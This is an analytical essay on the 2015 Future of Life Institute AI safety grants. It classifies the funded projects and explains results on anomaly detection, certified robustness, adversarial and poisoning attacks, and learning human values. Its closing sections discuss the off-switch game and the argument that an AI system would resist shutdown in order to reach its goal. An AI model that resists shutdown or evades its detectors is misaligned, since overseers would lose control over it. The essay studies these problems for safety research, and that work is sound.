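Bostrom's centre received nearly as much money as the ten learning-centred projects combined. The research projects shared $4,756,023, of which 36 per cent went to learning-centred projects and 23 per cent to learning-related ones.

FLI had expected to spend very roughly half of the money on computer science, and the 24 technical projects received 57 per cent. The policy centre received 22 per cent, close to the 20 per cent that FLI had expected for policy. Law, ethics, economics and forecasting together received 14 per cent. Education and conferences received under 7 per cent, less than half of what FLI had expected for education alone. The shortage of deep learning projects was therefore not due to a lack of money for computer science as a whole.

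### The borderline cases

Ten projects were hard to place. Steunebrink planned to study self-improving machines that make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep only those that experience supports. He never used the word "learning" in his abstract, but these machines fit the definition because their behaviour depends on experience, and they were the whole subject of the project. Herd's model was a neural network based on how the brain directs behaviour. He wanted to know whether its motives and concepts would drift during training, a question that arises only for a system that learns.

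Christiano's project is the hardest to classify. He proposed a system whose behaviour depends on what a human operator would have done if consulted. In his abstract for the Future of Life Institute, he warned of harm from "incorrectly predicting the human operator" but did not explain where the predictions would come from. In practice a machine would almost certainly have to learn them. Open Philanthropy, which had seen the full proposal, listed his project with Russell's and Evans's as an approach to learning what people value, but in the abstract alone learning is implied rather than central. His grant was only 50,000 dollars, so its classification has little effect on the totals.

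Parkes's project has a stronger case for moving up a class. He wanted to use mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested parties produce good results. Both concrete problems he chose involved agents that learn by trial and error. But his main question was about the rules between agents, and it would still apply if programmers had written the agents by hand.

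Conitzer planned to use machine learning to find out which factors affect people's moral judgements. He also planned to use moral philosophy, psychological surveys, game theory and the theory of group decisions. Ouyang's software would infer a program from a few examples of what the user wanted. In a sense this fits a program to data, though the examples mainly describe the task. Weller planned to study "evolving adaptive agents" as one of two themes, but did not specify how they would adapt.

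Ermon and Aiken worked on inference, which means computing what follows from an existing model. For example, an inference program can use a model of how pedestrians behave to compute the probability that one will cross the road. A learning program would change the model after observing pedestrians. Inference and learning overlap somewhat, because Aiken's programs would update their probabilities when they received new observations, which many statisticians would call learning.

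Veloso planned to mine robots' records of what they sense and do, and to turn the results into explanations. She mentioned learning systems only as an older example of AI that could explain itself. The robots might well have contained learned parts, but those parts are not the subject of the abstract.

### How the totals change with the rule

The next table applies narrower and wider tests to the 32 research projects.

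| Test | Projects | Dollars | Share of project money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions deep learning or deep networks | 2 | 141,642 | 3% |
| Mentions neural networks of any kind | 3 | 240,042 | 5% |
| Learning-centred, without Steunebrink | 9 | 1,497,920 | 31% |
| Learning-centred, as sorted above | 10 | 1,694,570 | 36% |
| Learning-centred, plus Christiano, Conitzer, Ouyang and Parkes | 14 | 2,244,320 | 47% |
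| Uses the word "learn" or "learning" for something in the planned work | 13 | 2,372,920 | 50% |
| Any role for learning, as sorted above | 17 | 2,769,320 | 58% |
| Any role for learning, plus Aiken, Ermon and Veloso | 20 | 3,320,133 | 70% |

The number of deep learning projects changes little with the counting rule. Judging by titles, there is only one. Reading the abstracts adds a second, because Sotala also planned to apply deep learning, and Herd's project makes three if any neural network counts, deep or not. Even then, 95 per cent of the project money went to work whose abstracts do not mention neural networks, though some of that work could still apply to deep networks. Rubinstein, for instance, wanted tools for testing learning systems in general.

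The share for learning in the broad sense is much less stable, ranging from about a third to more than two-thirds. It also depends on which text one reads. Conitzer, Parkes and Weld mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning only in their technical abstracts, so someone who read just the lay summaries would probably count their three projects, which received $600,000 in total, as non-learning.

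Searching for the word "learn" would not reliably identify the projects on learning systems either. It would miss Steunebrink's project and pick up those of Baum and Wooldridge, who used the word to describe what people would learn. It would also pick up the project of Fallenstein, who planned to build simple theoretical models but quoted a phrase from the priorities document about systems that learn from experience.

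In AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest author also used the abstracts to sort the grants, and warned that some might be in the wrong category. The survey groups spending into fields such as technical safety, strategy and ethics, so it can't be used to check the figures for learning systems.

### AI academics and AI risk researchers

Another way to sort the awards is by who led them. The academic group below contains computer scientists at universities and research institutes. The AI risk group contains Bostrom, Fallenstein, Evans, Grace, Cotton-Barratt, Baum, Sotala and Salamon, who are from MIRI, FHI and related organisations.

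Christiano and Steinhardt, who had ties to both groups before San Juan, have their own row. Christiano also co-founded the summer programme that Steinhardt's grant supported (Filan, 2021). The remaining six people worked mainly in other subjects, including law, economics and the study of the brain.

| Lead researchers | All awards | Dollars | Share of all money | Research projects | Share of project money |
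|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic computer scientists | 21 | 3,480,471 | 52% | 20 | 72% |
| AI risk researchers | 8 | 2,377,949 | 35% | 6 | 16% |
| Both | 2 | 138,050 | 2% | 1 | 1% |
| Others | 6 | 708,360 | 11% | 5 | 11% |

The large share for AI risk researchers is mostly due to Bostrom's centre. Excluding its grant, they received 17 per cent of the remaining money. The academics ranged from people near the start of their careers, such as Kumar, to established figures such as Rossi, Dietterich and Veloso. Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* identifies Dietterich as the president of AAAI and Veloso as a past president. Rossi, Dietterich and Veloso together received 675,000 dollars, not much less than the 766,192 for all six research projects led by AI risk researchers.

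Open Philanthropy counted eight grants to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and had long been interested in AI risk. It listed two further grants, to Salamon's centre and Steinhardt's summer programme. The total of ten matches the combined total of the AI risk and "both" rows, but Open Philanthropy did not name the eight, so they may not be the same ten grants.

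The academics were somewhat more likely than the AI risk researchers to work on learning. Learning-centred projects received 40 per cent of the academics' project money and 32 per cent of the AI risk researchers'. Including learning-related projects raises the academics' share to 67 per cent and leaves the AI risk researchers' share unchanged. Academics led all five projects on making learning systems reliable, those of Dietterich, Li, Liang, Rubinstein and Ziebart. The two learning-centred projects led by AI risk researchers, Evans and Sotala, were both about human values, as was Russell's project.

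Eight of the academics' twenty projects also had no role for learning, including Kumar's, which dealt with the Gödel obstacle that MIRI had worked on for years. MIRI said that Fallenstein would collaborate with Kumar, and that Jessica Taylor, who was about to join the institute, would work with Evans. Counting its own two grants, MIRI had a part in four projects, of which only Evans's was mainly about a learning system. The four were worth 563,272 dollars in total, or 12 per cent of the project money.

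## The projects on making learning systems reliable

Dietterich, Liang, Ziebart, Li and Rubinstein shared about $810,000 for five projects on making learning systems reliable. All five started from the problem of distribution shift, which Steinhardt and Yudkowsky had argued about in 2013. A deployed system encounters objects it has never seen, weather missing from its training data, and people who want it to fail. No method can cover every unfamiliar case, so each researcher had to make assumptions about those cases, and any guarantee depends on those assumptions being right.

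### Dietterich and the unknown unknowns

When the Future of Life Institute announced the grants, Dietterich divided the history of AI into stages. Early researchers worked on "known knowns", problems such as chess in which the program has all the facts. From the 1980s, researchers worked on "known unknowns", attaching probabilities to possibilities that the designers had thought of. Dietterich wanted to study "unknown unknowns", which the designers had not anticipated. In *Anomaly Detection in Machine Learning and Computer Vision*, he gives the example of a self-driving car trained in Europe that meets a kangaroo in Australia. An ordinary classifier has to choose among the categories it knows, so it might call the kangaroo a deer.

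Dietterich proposed to build on conformal prediction, a method that turns any measure of strangeness into a score with a known error rate. The designers set aside some calibration cases that the system did not train on, and measure how strange each one looks. When a new case arrives, they count how many calibration cases look at least as strange. If there are n calibration cases and r of them do, the new case scores

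p = (r + 1)/(n + 1).

Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and 2 look at least as strange as the new one. The new case's score is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. A system with a threshold of 0.05 abstains and leaves the decision to a person.

The threshold limits false alarms. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking of all 100 cases by strangeness. It scores 0.05 or less only if it is among the five strangest, so the system will abstain on about 5 per cent of ordinary cases, however crude its measure of strangeness. A full conformal classifier repeats the calculation for every possible label and returns every label that scores above the threshold. The returned set contains the right label at least 95 per cent of the time.

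This guarantee fails for the kangaroo because its true label is not on the list, so no set of labels can contain it. The kangaroo also comes from a different source than the calibration cases, so it could rank anywhere among them. If 20 of the 99 calibration cases are blurry pictures that look at least as strange as the kangaroo, it scores 0.21 and the car keeps driving. The threshold limits how often the car stops for ordinary animals, but not how often it misses a new kind. Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, taught prediction sets as a method for a closed world and turned to anomaly detection for new categories.

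In slides for an FLI workshop in January 2017, Dietterich (2017) set the goal of detecting unknown unknowns with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, the type that statistical learning theory offers for error rates. His group published such a guarantee the next year in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018). The paper acknowledged grants from FLI and the National Science Foundation and a gift from the technology company Huawei.

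Liu and colleagues gave the example of a system that classifies insects in freshwater samples so that scientists can spot environmental changes. Some insects will belong to species missing from the training data, and they call these insects aliens. They wanted the system to flag, say, 95 per cent of the aliens, and a scientist would then examine each flagged insect. They assumed two datasets, a clean one with only known species and an unlabelled mixture in which a known fraction α are aliens. An anomaly detector trained on the clean data scores how strange each insect is.

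For any threshold t, let F₀(t), F_m(t) and F_a(t) be the shares of clean, mixed and alien insects that score t or less. The mixture consists of ordinary insects and aliens in the proportions 1 − α and α, so

F_a(t) = (F_m(t) − (1 − α)F₀(t))/α.

This gives the share of aliens that a threshold would miss, even though nobody has identified any aliens. Suppose a tenth of the mixture are aliens, and 85 per cent of the clean insects and 77 per cent of the mixture score below the threshold. Then F_a is (0.77 − 0.9 × 0.85)/0.1 = 0.05. Flagging every insect above the threshold would catch 95 per cent of the aliens, along with 15 per cent of the ordinary insects.

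The method needs a lot of data because dividing by α magnifies small errors. If the 77 per cent in the example should have been 78, the threshold would miss 15 per cent of the aliens instead of 5. Liu and colleagues proved that, with n insects in each dataset, the threshold misses no more than a share q + ε of the aliens, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

n > ½ ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)².

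Here q is the target miss rate, and ε is an allowance for limited data. If α is 0.1 and q, ε and δ are all 0.05, each dataset must contain about 315,000 insects to guarantee that the system catches 90 per cent of the aliens. If only 1 per cent of the mixture are aliens, that number rises to about 35 million.

The guarantee holds no matter how poor the anomaly detector is, though a poor one raises more false alarms. But the insects must be independent draws, and future aliens must come from the same distribution as those in the mixture. The guarantee also requires knowing α or an upper limit on it. Liu and colleagues point out that this type of guarantee makes no sense when an adversary can choose the aliens.

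In experiments on artificial data, Liu and colleagues aimed to catch 98 per cent of the aliens. With 100 cases in each dataset and 1 per cent aliens in the mixture, the method caught 71 per cent on average. With 10,000 cases it caught 93 per cent, and 97.5 per cent when a tenth of the mixture were aliens, so it came close to its target with far less data than the theorem requires. On standard datasets, it raised false alarms on 3.6 to 26.9 per cent of ordinary cases, more often with images. When they overstated α by up to one percentage point, the system caught slightly more aliens, but its false alarm rate rose by 33.6 percentage points in the worst case. Extra false alarms are tolerable for a biologist examining insects, but a car that braked for a quarter of the ordinary things it saw would be unusable.

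According to Thomas G. Dietterich's web page, his group also worked on explaining anomalies to people, and he later moved from anomaly detection in data with hand-designed features to anomaly detection in deep learning. Conformal prediction has since become popular with people who build deep networks, including language models. It still cannot guarantee that a new category will be detected if it was absent from the calibration data, and this mathematical limit applies to any model.

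### Liang, Steinhardt and the worst case

In *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning*, their slides for an FLI workshop, Liang, Steinhardt and Khani (2017) asked whether a low average error is enough. A model that is wrong in only 1 per cent of cases can still cause frequent mistakes when it is used. A program that searches for the action with the highest predicted value may pick one whose value the model has overestimated, and an attacker will look for such errors on purpose.

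In the grant proposal, Liang planned to address this with minimax learning, which means choosing the model whose worst result is least bad. If θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and P for a family of conditions, the aim is

min over θ of max over p in P of E_p[loss],

where E_p is the average under condition p. Suppose one vision system makes errors on 2 per cent of images in sunshine and 30 per cent in snow, and another makes errors on 5 and 10 per cent. If 95 per cent of the training images show sunshine, the first has an average error of 3.4 per cent and the second 5.25. Ordinary training favours the first system. Minimax learning favours the second, because its worst error is 10 per cent instead of 30. The designers still have to choose P. If they leave out fog, the method gives them no protection against fog, and if they include every conceivable condition, no model will do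 well.

By the time of the workshop, the group had results on two other ideas. Fereshte Khani worked on models that can answer "don't know". Her method considers all the models in a family that fit the training data perfectly, and answers only if they agree. If one of them is right about everything, a unanimous answer must be right. Checking them all is slow, so the program picks two at random and abstains when they differ. The group tested this on GeoQuery, a set of questions such as "What is the population of Texas?", with 800 examples for training and 280 for testing. The guarantee holds only if the family contains a perfect model, so a few wrong labels in the training data could break it.

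Steinhardt, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", worked with Liang on estimating a model's error without labels. This would be useful after a distribution shift, when a system has plenty of new data but nobody has labelled it. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, used agreement between different parts of a model as evidence that the model is right. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists this paper among the programme's results, and the published version acknowledges an FLI grant and two fellowships from other funders.

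A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three classifiers look at different parts of an image and decide between two labels. They make their mistakes independently, and each is equally accurate on both labels. If their accuracies are a₁, a₂ and a₃, and the first two agree in a share s₁₂ of cases, then

2s₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1),

and the same holds for the other pairs. Suppose the agreement rates are 74 per cent for the first and second classifiers, 66 for the first and third, and 62 for the second and third. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the last gives (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so a₁ is 0.9. The other accuracies come out as 0.8 and 0.7, and nobody has looked at a label. The equations also have a solution in which the accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, because agreement can't reveal whether the two labels have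 been swapped. Two classifiers would give only one equation for two unknown accuracies.

The theorem that Steinhardt and Liang proved is more general. It assumes that each input x splits into three parts, x₁, x₂ and x₃, which are independent of one another given the true label y. It also assumes that the loss has the form A(θ; x) − f₁(θ; x₁, y) − f₂(θ; x₂, y) − f₃(θ; x₃, y). Under these assumptions, for any ε and δ between 0 and 1, their algorithm needs

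m = poly(k, 1/π_min, 1/λ, τ) × log(2/δ)/ε²

unlabelled examples. With probability 1 − δ, it then estimates to within ε how common each class is and the average of each f for every pairing of a predicted class with a true class, except that it cannot tell which class has which name. The model's average loss follows from these numbers if the model at least matches the true classes better than any reshuffling of them would.

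In the formula, "poly" stands for a polynomial, k is the number of classes, π_min is the frequency of the rarest class, and τ measures how large the f values are. The quantity λ measures how well the parts distinguish the classes. If the parts contain no information about the label, λ is zero and no amount of data is enough. The theorem sets no limit on how much the new data can differ from the training data. The model can be a neural network if separate branches handle the three parts and the network adds their outputs.

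Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. To satisfy their assumption, they built each image by taking every third pixel from each of three different images of the same digit. They trained a model on 10,000 normal images and estimated its error on 10,000 dimmed by varying amounts. The estimates were accurate even for heavy dimming. But Steinhardt and Liang had built the images to fit the theorem, so the experiment is better evidence that the algorithm works than that it is useful. In real images, the parts of a digit are related even among images with the same label, because people write a 4 in several ways. They showed how to allow for such subtypes, but called the three-part assumption the most restrictive element of their work and left open what happens when the parts are only roughly independent.

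### Certified robustness

Liang's minimax plan produced more results in work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Researchers kept proposing defences that stopped the known attacks, and others kept finding stronger attacks. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tried to end this race in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* by looking for a certificate, a proof that no attack of a given kind can succeed. The family of conditions here is the set of all images that differ from the original by at most ε in each pixel. The work fits Liang's proposal closely, but the January 2018 preprint lists no funders, so it is not evidence that FLI paid for the work.

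Let f(x) be the score a model gives to the wrong class minus the score it gives to the right one, so the model makes a mistake when f(x) is above zero. In a linear model, each pixel has a fixed weight, which is the amount f changes when that pixel's value rises by one. The worst attack moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, which raises f by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For three pixels with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, that sum is 3.5. If an image has f = −0.5, changes of up to 0.1 per pixel can raise f only to −0.15, so the model still classifies the image correctly. Changes of 0.2 could raise f to 0.2 and cause a mistake.

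In a neural network, the effect of each pixel varies from one image to another. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore used the largest effect the pixels could have anywhere within the permitted range. Finding that maximum exactly takes too long, so they instead solved a semidefinite program, an easier problem whose solution is never below the true maximum. If this upper bound on f is below zero, no permitted change can fool the network. They also included the bound in training, so that the network learned to be both accurate and easy to certify.

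They tried this on MNIST with a network that had one hidden layer of 500 units. It misclassified 4.2 per cent of the unaltered test images. They proved that no attack can raise this above 35 per cent by changing each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A strong known attack reached about 15 per cent, so the true worst case is between about 15 and 35 per cent. The gap is partly due to the proof method, which can overestimate the worst case.

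Each certificate worked well only for networks trained with it in mind. Zico Kolter and Eric Wong had independently developed another certificate and used it to guarantee at most 26 per cent error for a network of the same design, which they had trained. When Raghunathan and colleagues applied each certificate to the other group's network, the guaranteed limits on error were 93 and 99 per cent, which are almost useless, although both networks held up fairly well against actual attacks. They compared the problem to verifying ordinary software. Checking an arbitrary program is hopeless in general, but people can write programs that are easy to verify, and perhaps they can train networks in the same way. This work is close to the verification research proposed in the priorities document, applied to a system that learns.

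The group then tried to certify networks that other people had trained, and obtained meaningful guarantees for three of them in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) considered a slightly simplified version of the attack and proved that this certificate is exact for networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions. But Zhang found that it is usually too cautious for networks with several hidden layers. Depth therefore remained a problem, because most of the networks that people wanted to use had many layers.

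A later technique, randomised smoothing, certifies much larger image networks by adding random noise to many copies of an image and taking the most common classification. The larger obstacle by 2026 is defining which changes to the input a guarantee should cover. A limit on changes to pixels is easy to define, but nobody has a comparable definition of all the ways a person might word a harmful request to a language model.

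### Ziebart's game against the data

Ziebart noticed that statistical models are often most confident where they have least reason to be. In logistic regression, a common type of classifier, the logarithm of the odds grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary between two classes. If a case one unit from the boundary gets a probability of 73 per cent, a case ten units away gets 99.995 per cent, even if all the training data lay within two units of it. Ziebart wanted machines to say "I don't know" in such situations, as people would.

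He proposed to treat prediction as a game. The predictor chooses probabilities for each label, and an imaginary opponent chooses the true probabilities so as to make those predictions as bad as possible. The opponent must stay consistent with the training data. For the usual logarithmic loss, the predictor solves

min over P̂ of max over P̌ in Ξ of E[−log P̂(y | x)],

where P̂ is the prediction and P̌ is the opponent's choice. The set Ξ contains all the conditional probabilities that reproduce certain averages found in the training data. The expectation takes x from the data the system will meet in use and y from P̌.

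The opponent does best by making the labels as random as the training data allow, because random labels are the hardest to predict. A standard calculation then gives

P̂(y | x) ∝ exp[(P_train(x)/P_use(x)) θ·φ(x, y)],

where φ(x, y) lists the features whose averages the opponent must match, and θ contains the weights the system learns for them. The ratio appears because an input counts towards the constraints according to how common it was in training, and towards the loss according to how common it is in use.

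When an input is equally common in training and in use, the ratio is 1 and the formula is ordinary logistic regression. If the features then give one of two labels a lead of 3, that label gets a probability of 95 per cent. If the input was a tenth as common in training as in use, the lead shrinks to 0.3 and the probability falls to 57 per cent. If the training data included no such inputs, the ratio is zero and both labels get 50 per cent. The predictor becomes less confident because the data no longer constrain the opponent.

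The older approach, reweighting, uses the inverse of this ratio. It counts a training example 100 times if such cases are 100 times as common in use as in training, so a few odd examples can dominate the result. Steinhardt and Liang noted that reweighting works only for small shifts. Ziebart's predictor gives uncertain predictions where reweighting would rely heavily on a few examples.

Both methods assume covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. A kangaroo violates this assumption, and so does a change in what people mean by a word. The designers also need the ratio, which they can estimate for a handful of measurements. It is very hard to estimate for photographs, because almost every new image differs from all the training images in thousands of pixels. This is probably why the method did not become a common way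 to train large networks. The method can also be too cautious, since a system that answers "50 per cent" to everything unfamiliar is safe only if somebody else can make the decision.

The Future of Life Institute lists two papers from 2016 that match the project. *Robust Covariate Shift Regression*, by Xiangli Chen and colleagues, extended the approach to predicting numbers. The other paper, by Rizal Fathony and colleagues, applied the idea of an adversarial game to choosing among several classes. Ziebart had also proposed to penalize some mistakes more than others and to study active learning, in which a system chooses which cases a person should label.

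### Li and perturbed images

Fuxin Li had moved from Georgia Tech to Oregon State University, where Dietterich worked, by the time FLI profiled him (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Fuxin Li*). He planned to find out when a deep image network will be wrong. Part of the work was to explain why the usual training procedure, which adjusts the network on small batches of images, produces accurate networks. The other part was to estimate confidence from how far a new image lies from the region where the network works well. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, so a network has little basis for judging an image far outside that part. A robot could use the estimate to avoid a dangerous manoeuvre based on a doubtful prediction.

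A network's own confidence is a poor guide, as Li and Li (2017), in *Characterizing adversarial examples in deep networks with convolutional filter statistics*, illustrated with a picture of a panda. Their slides give the network's confidence in "giant panda" as 99.32 per cent. After one small change to the pixels, the network was 95.15 per cent confident that it was looking at a goldfish, and after another, 93.89 per cent confident that it was looking at a shark. To find such a change, an attacker looks for the ΔI that maximises

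f_c(I + ΔI) − λ‖ΔI‖²,

where I is the image, f_c is the network's score for the false class c, and the last term keeps the change small. High confidence is exactly what the attacker optimises for.

Li and Li (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, looked for signs of image tampering in the outputs of a network's filters. Image networks contain many filters, each of which responds to a small pattern wherever it occurs in the picture. A tampered image may look normal to a person but produce filter outputs with unusual statistics. A separate detector can then flag the image without any change to the main network.

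Detectors of this kind proved fragile. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for a change that fools both the detector and the network. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten detection methods in 2017 and, according to Raghunathan and colleagues, showed that strong attacks could defeat essentially all known methods. Detection may still help against accidental faults or careless attackers, but it doesn't provide the safeguard Li had in mind if someone is deliberately trying to fool the system.

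In February 2017, the Future of Life Institute's *Making Deep Learning More Robust* reported that Li's team would soon extend its approach to networks that process sequences and to deep reinforcement learning. Confidence estimates would be particularly useful in reinforcement learning, because an agent acts on its predictions and its actions affect what it sees next.

### Rubinstein and hostile data

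Rubinstein wanted engineers to be able to test a learning system for weaknesses before an attacker found them. His abstract in the Future of Life Institute's list of grants mentions online advertising, credit scoring, computer security and electricity networks as areas where people have a reason to cheat. They can alter an input after the system has been trained, as a spammer does by rewording a message to get past a filter. Researchers call this evasion. They can also plant misleading examples in the training data, which is called poisoning, for instance by getting many people to mark harmless messages as spam.

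Rubinstein proposed treating both as optimisation problems, in which a program searches for the most damaging change within a set limit. At each step, the program makes a small change that increases the damage. If the total change then exceeds the limit, the program moves back to the nearest permitted point. This requires calculating how the damage responds to every part of the data. Automatic differentiation, which derives this directly from a program's code, would let one tool test many different models.

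Like red-teaming, this kind of test can't show that a system has no weaknesses, so it complements a certificate. In the MNIST experiment, the attack showed that the worst-case error was at least about 15 per cent, and the certificate showed that it was at most 35 per cent. Steinhardt, Liang and Pang Wei Koh also published work on certificates against poisoning in 2017.

Rubinstein mainly promised usable software. The only software release on the Future of Life Institute's list of results from the entire programme is Platzer's theorem prover, though most of the list dates from 2016 and may not include later work. The list does include a 2016 paper that Rubinstein co-wrote on differential privacy, a way of limiting what people can learn about individuals from a system trained on their data. The need he identified has grown, and developers now routinely attack their own models before release.

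### Promises and results

| Project | Planned in 2015 | Main results | Not delivered or still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietterich | Safe prediction and action among unknown unknowns | A guarantee for detecting new categories | The same guarantee when α is unknown or an adversary chooses the cases; comparable results for reinforcement learning |
| Liang | Minimax learning, learning from partial labels, and detection of failures in use | "Don't know" answers, error estimates without labels, robustness certificates | Tight certificates for deep networks; weaker assumptions about independence |
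| Ziebart | Cautious prediction under covariate shift | Game-based methods for regression and classification | Use with images and other complex inputs |
| Li | An account of why training works, and confidence estimates for deep networks | A detector for perturbed images | A detector that withstands informed attackers |
| Rubinstein | General software for testing learning systems | A related paper on privacy | The software, as far as FLI's list shows |

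The researchers made more progress on prediction than on action. Dietterich had planned reinforcement learning systems that would put avoiding unsafe outcomes before pursuing their goals and would ask people for help. His 2017 slides included the narrower aim of detecting when a system that imitates a person has reached an unfamiliar situation. The 2018 guarantee applies to a classifier that sorts cases one at a time. An agent is harder to protect because its own decisions can take it into unfamiliar situations, and because an alarm is little help after a harmful action.

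The theorems were also strongest for models much simpler than the ones people were starting to deploy. This was partly a choice, since researchers can prove more about a small network than a large one. The detection guarantee can work with a deep network, and Liu and colleagues tried it on one, but it then depends on whatever strangeness score the network provides.

Liang had set the most ambitious goal, which was to lay the groundwork for AI systems that were safe by design. In his proposal, he compared it to the statistical learning theory that machine learning had relied on for 25 years. His group instead produced several separate guarantees, each with its own assumptions. An engineer could use one where its assumptions hold, but would still have to check whether they hold once the system is in use. Liang had planned to automate that check with tests that run while the system operates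 and trigger a fallback when an assumption fails. The error estimates come closest to such a test, but they depend on an independence assumption that also needs checking.

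## The projects on learning what people want

Russell, Evans, Christiano, Conitzer and Sotala shared about $840,000 to work on machines that would learn what people want from their actions or judgements, as the priorities document had suggested. The projects on reliability took the right answers as given, such as the species of an insect or the animal in a photograph, but nobody has a list of right answers for what people want. All five researchers also faced the difficulty that people make mistakes, so a machine that watches them needs a good model of those mistakes before it can learn what people value.

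### How to infer a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell introduced in 1998, works back from behaviour to the reward behind it. Suppose a machine sees a person in situations s₁, s₂ and so on, and records the actions a₁, a₂ and so on. The person's reward depends on unknown numbers θ, such as how much they like coffee. For any guess at θ, let Q_θ(s, a) be the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s. In the usual model, the person chooses better actions with higher probability:

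P(a | s, θ) = exp(α Q_θ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(α Q_θ(s, b)),

where the sum covers every action b that is available. If α is zero, the person chooses at random. The larger α is, the more reliably the person picks the best action. Bayes' rule then turns the observed actions into probabilities for θ:

P(θ | a₁, …, a_T) ∝ P(θ) × P(a₁ | s₁, θ) × … × P(a_T | s_T, θ).

Suppose someone drinks coffee on three mornings and tea on one. The machine starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that coffee is worth one unit more to this person than tea, or one unit less. With α = 1, someone who prefers coffee chooses it 73 per cent of the time, and someone who prefers tea chooses coffee 27 per cent of the time. The one tea cancels one of the coffees, and the other two coffees give odds of about 7.4 to 1 that the person prefers coffee, a probability of 88 per cent.

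A machine that assumed perfect rationality could not explain these four mornings with either hypothesis, because a perfectly rational person with a preference would have the same drink every day. If it also allowed for the possibility that the person likes both drinks equally, it would conclude that they do. Indifference is a general problem for the method, because any behaviour is optimal for someone who cares about nothing.

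A machine that assumes people are perfectly rational will also mistake their limitations for preferences. In his proposal, Evans pointed out that people plan routes less well than Google Maps because they can't compare as many roads. A machine that assumed their routes were optimal would infer that they prefer longer drives. Russell's example, in the Future of Life Institute's summary of his project, was that people's failure to cure cancer should not count as evidence that they don't care about it.

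A moderate value of α allows for random slips, which tend to cancel out over many observations, but it doesn't help with habits. Evans used the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes they could stop. With α = 1 and a difference of one unit between smoking and not smoking, ten days of smoking give odds of about 22,000 to 1 that this person prefers to smoke. Further observations only increase the odds in favor of the wrong answer.

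### Russell and the cooperative game

Russell proposed to extend inverse reinforcement learning into a game between a person and a machine. His group published the result in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). They started with two flaws in the obvious plan of having a robot learn a person's reward and adopt it. One is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning would start wanting coffee itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's goal to get the person what the person wants.

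The standard method also wrongly assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. Watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor way for a robot to learn to make it. A good teacher would show the robot where the spare beans are and what to do if somebody leaves the pot on the hotplate, and the robot would ask questions.

In the cooperative game, the person and the robot both act, and both receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the person's action and a_R is the robot's. Only the person knows θ. This gives the robot a reason to learn θ and the person a reason to teach it, even though neither learning nor teaching is an explicit goal.

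Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples slightly more. If the person ignored the robot, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02 on their own turn, but the robot infers that they are nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

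If the person makes two staples and the robot makes 90 more, the result is worth 92(1 − θ). If the person makes one of each and the robot makes 50 of each, it is worth 51. Teaching stops being worthwhile where these values are equal, at θ = 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, the person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. An expert who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5. People who know that a robot is learning from them will therefore break the assumption in standard inverse reinforcement learning that they act as if the robot weren't there.

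The group tested this on a simulated robot moving around a grid, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. Demonstrations designed to teach led the robot to better behaviour than expert ones, which went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there. A program gave the demonstrations, so the experiment does not show how real people teach. A second test varied how rational the robot expected the demonstrator to be, and the robot did best with an intermediate value. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between reward functions that have the same best path.

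The group proved that the best strategies in the game depend only on the current situation and the robot's probabilities for θ, so the players can ignore the rest of the history. This reduces the game to a planning problem for a single agent, which is still hard to solve exactly. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut the complexity by a further exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the person be rational. A deeper limitation is that the original solution assumes both players have agreed on their strategies in advance, although designers can program only the robot to follow such an agreement.

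### The off-switch game

The same group then asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. LeCun and others had argued in 2015 that a machine would have no reason to resist unless somebody programmed it to protect itself. Russell answered that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which summed up the argument about control in the priorities document. MIRI's work on corrigibility had at best produced an agent that was indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off.

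*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose goal is to do whatever is best for a person, but which doesn't know whether the action it is considering is good for them. The robot can bypass the person and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

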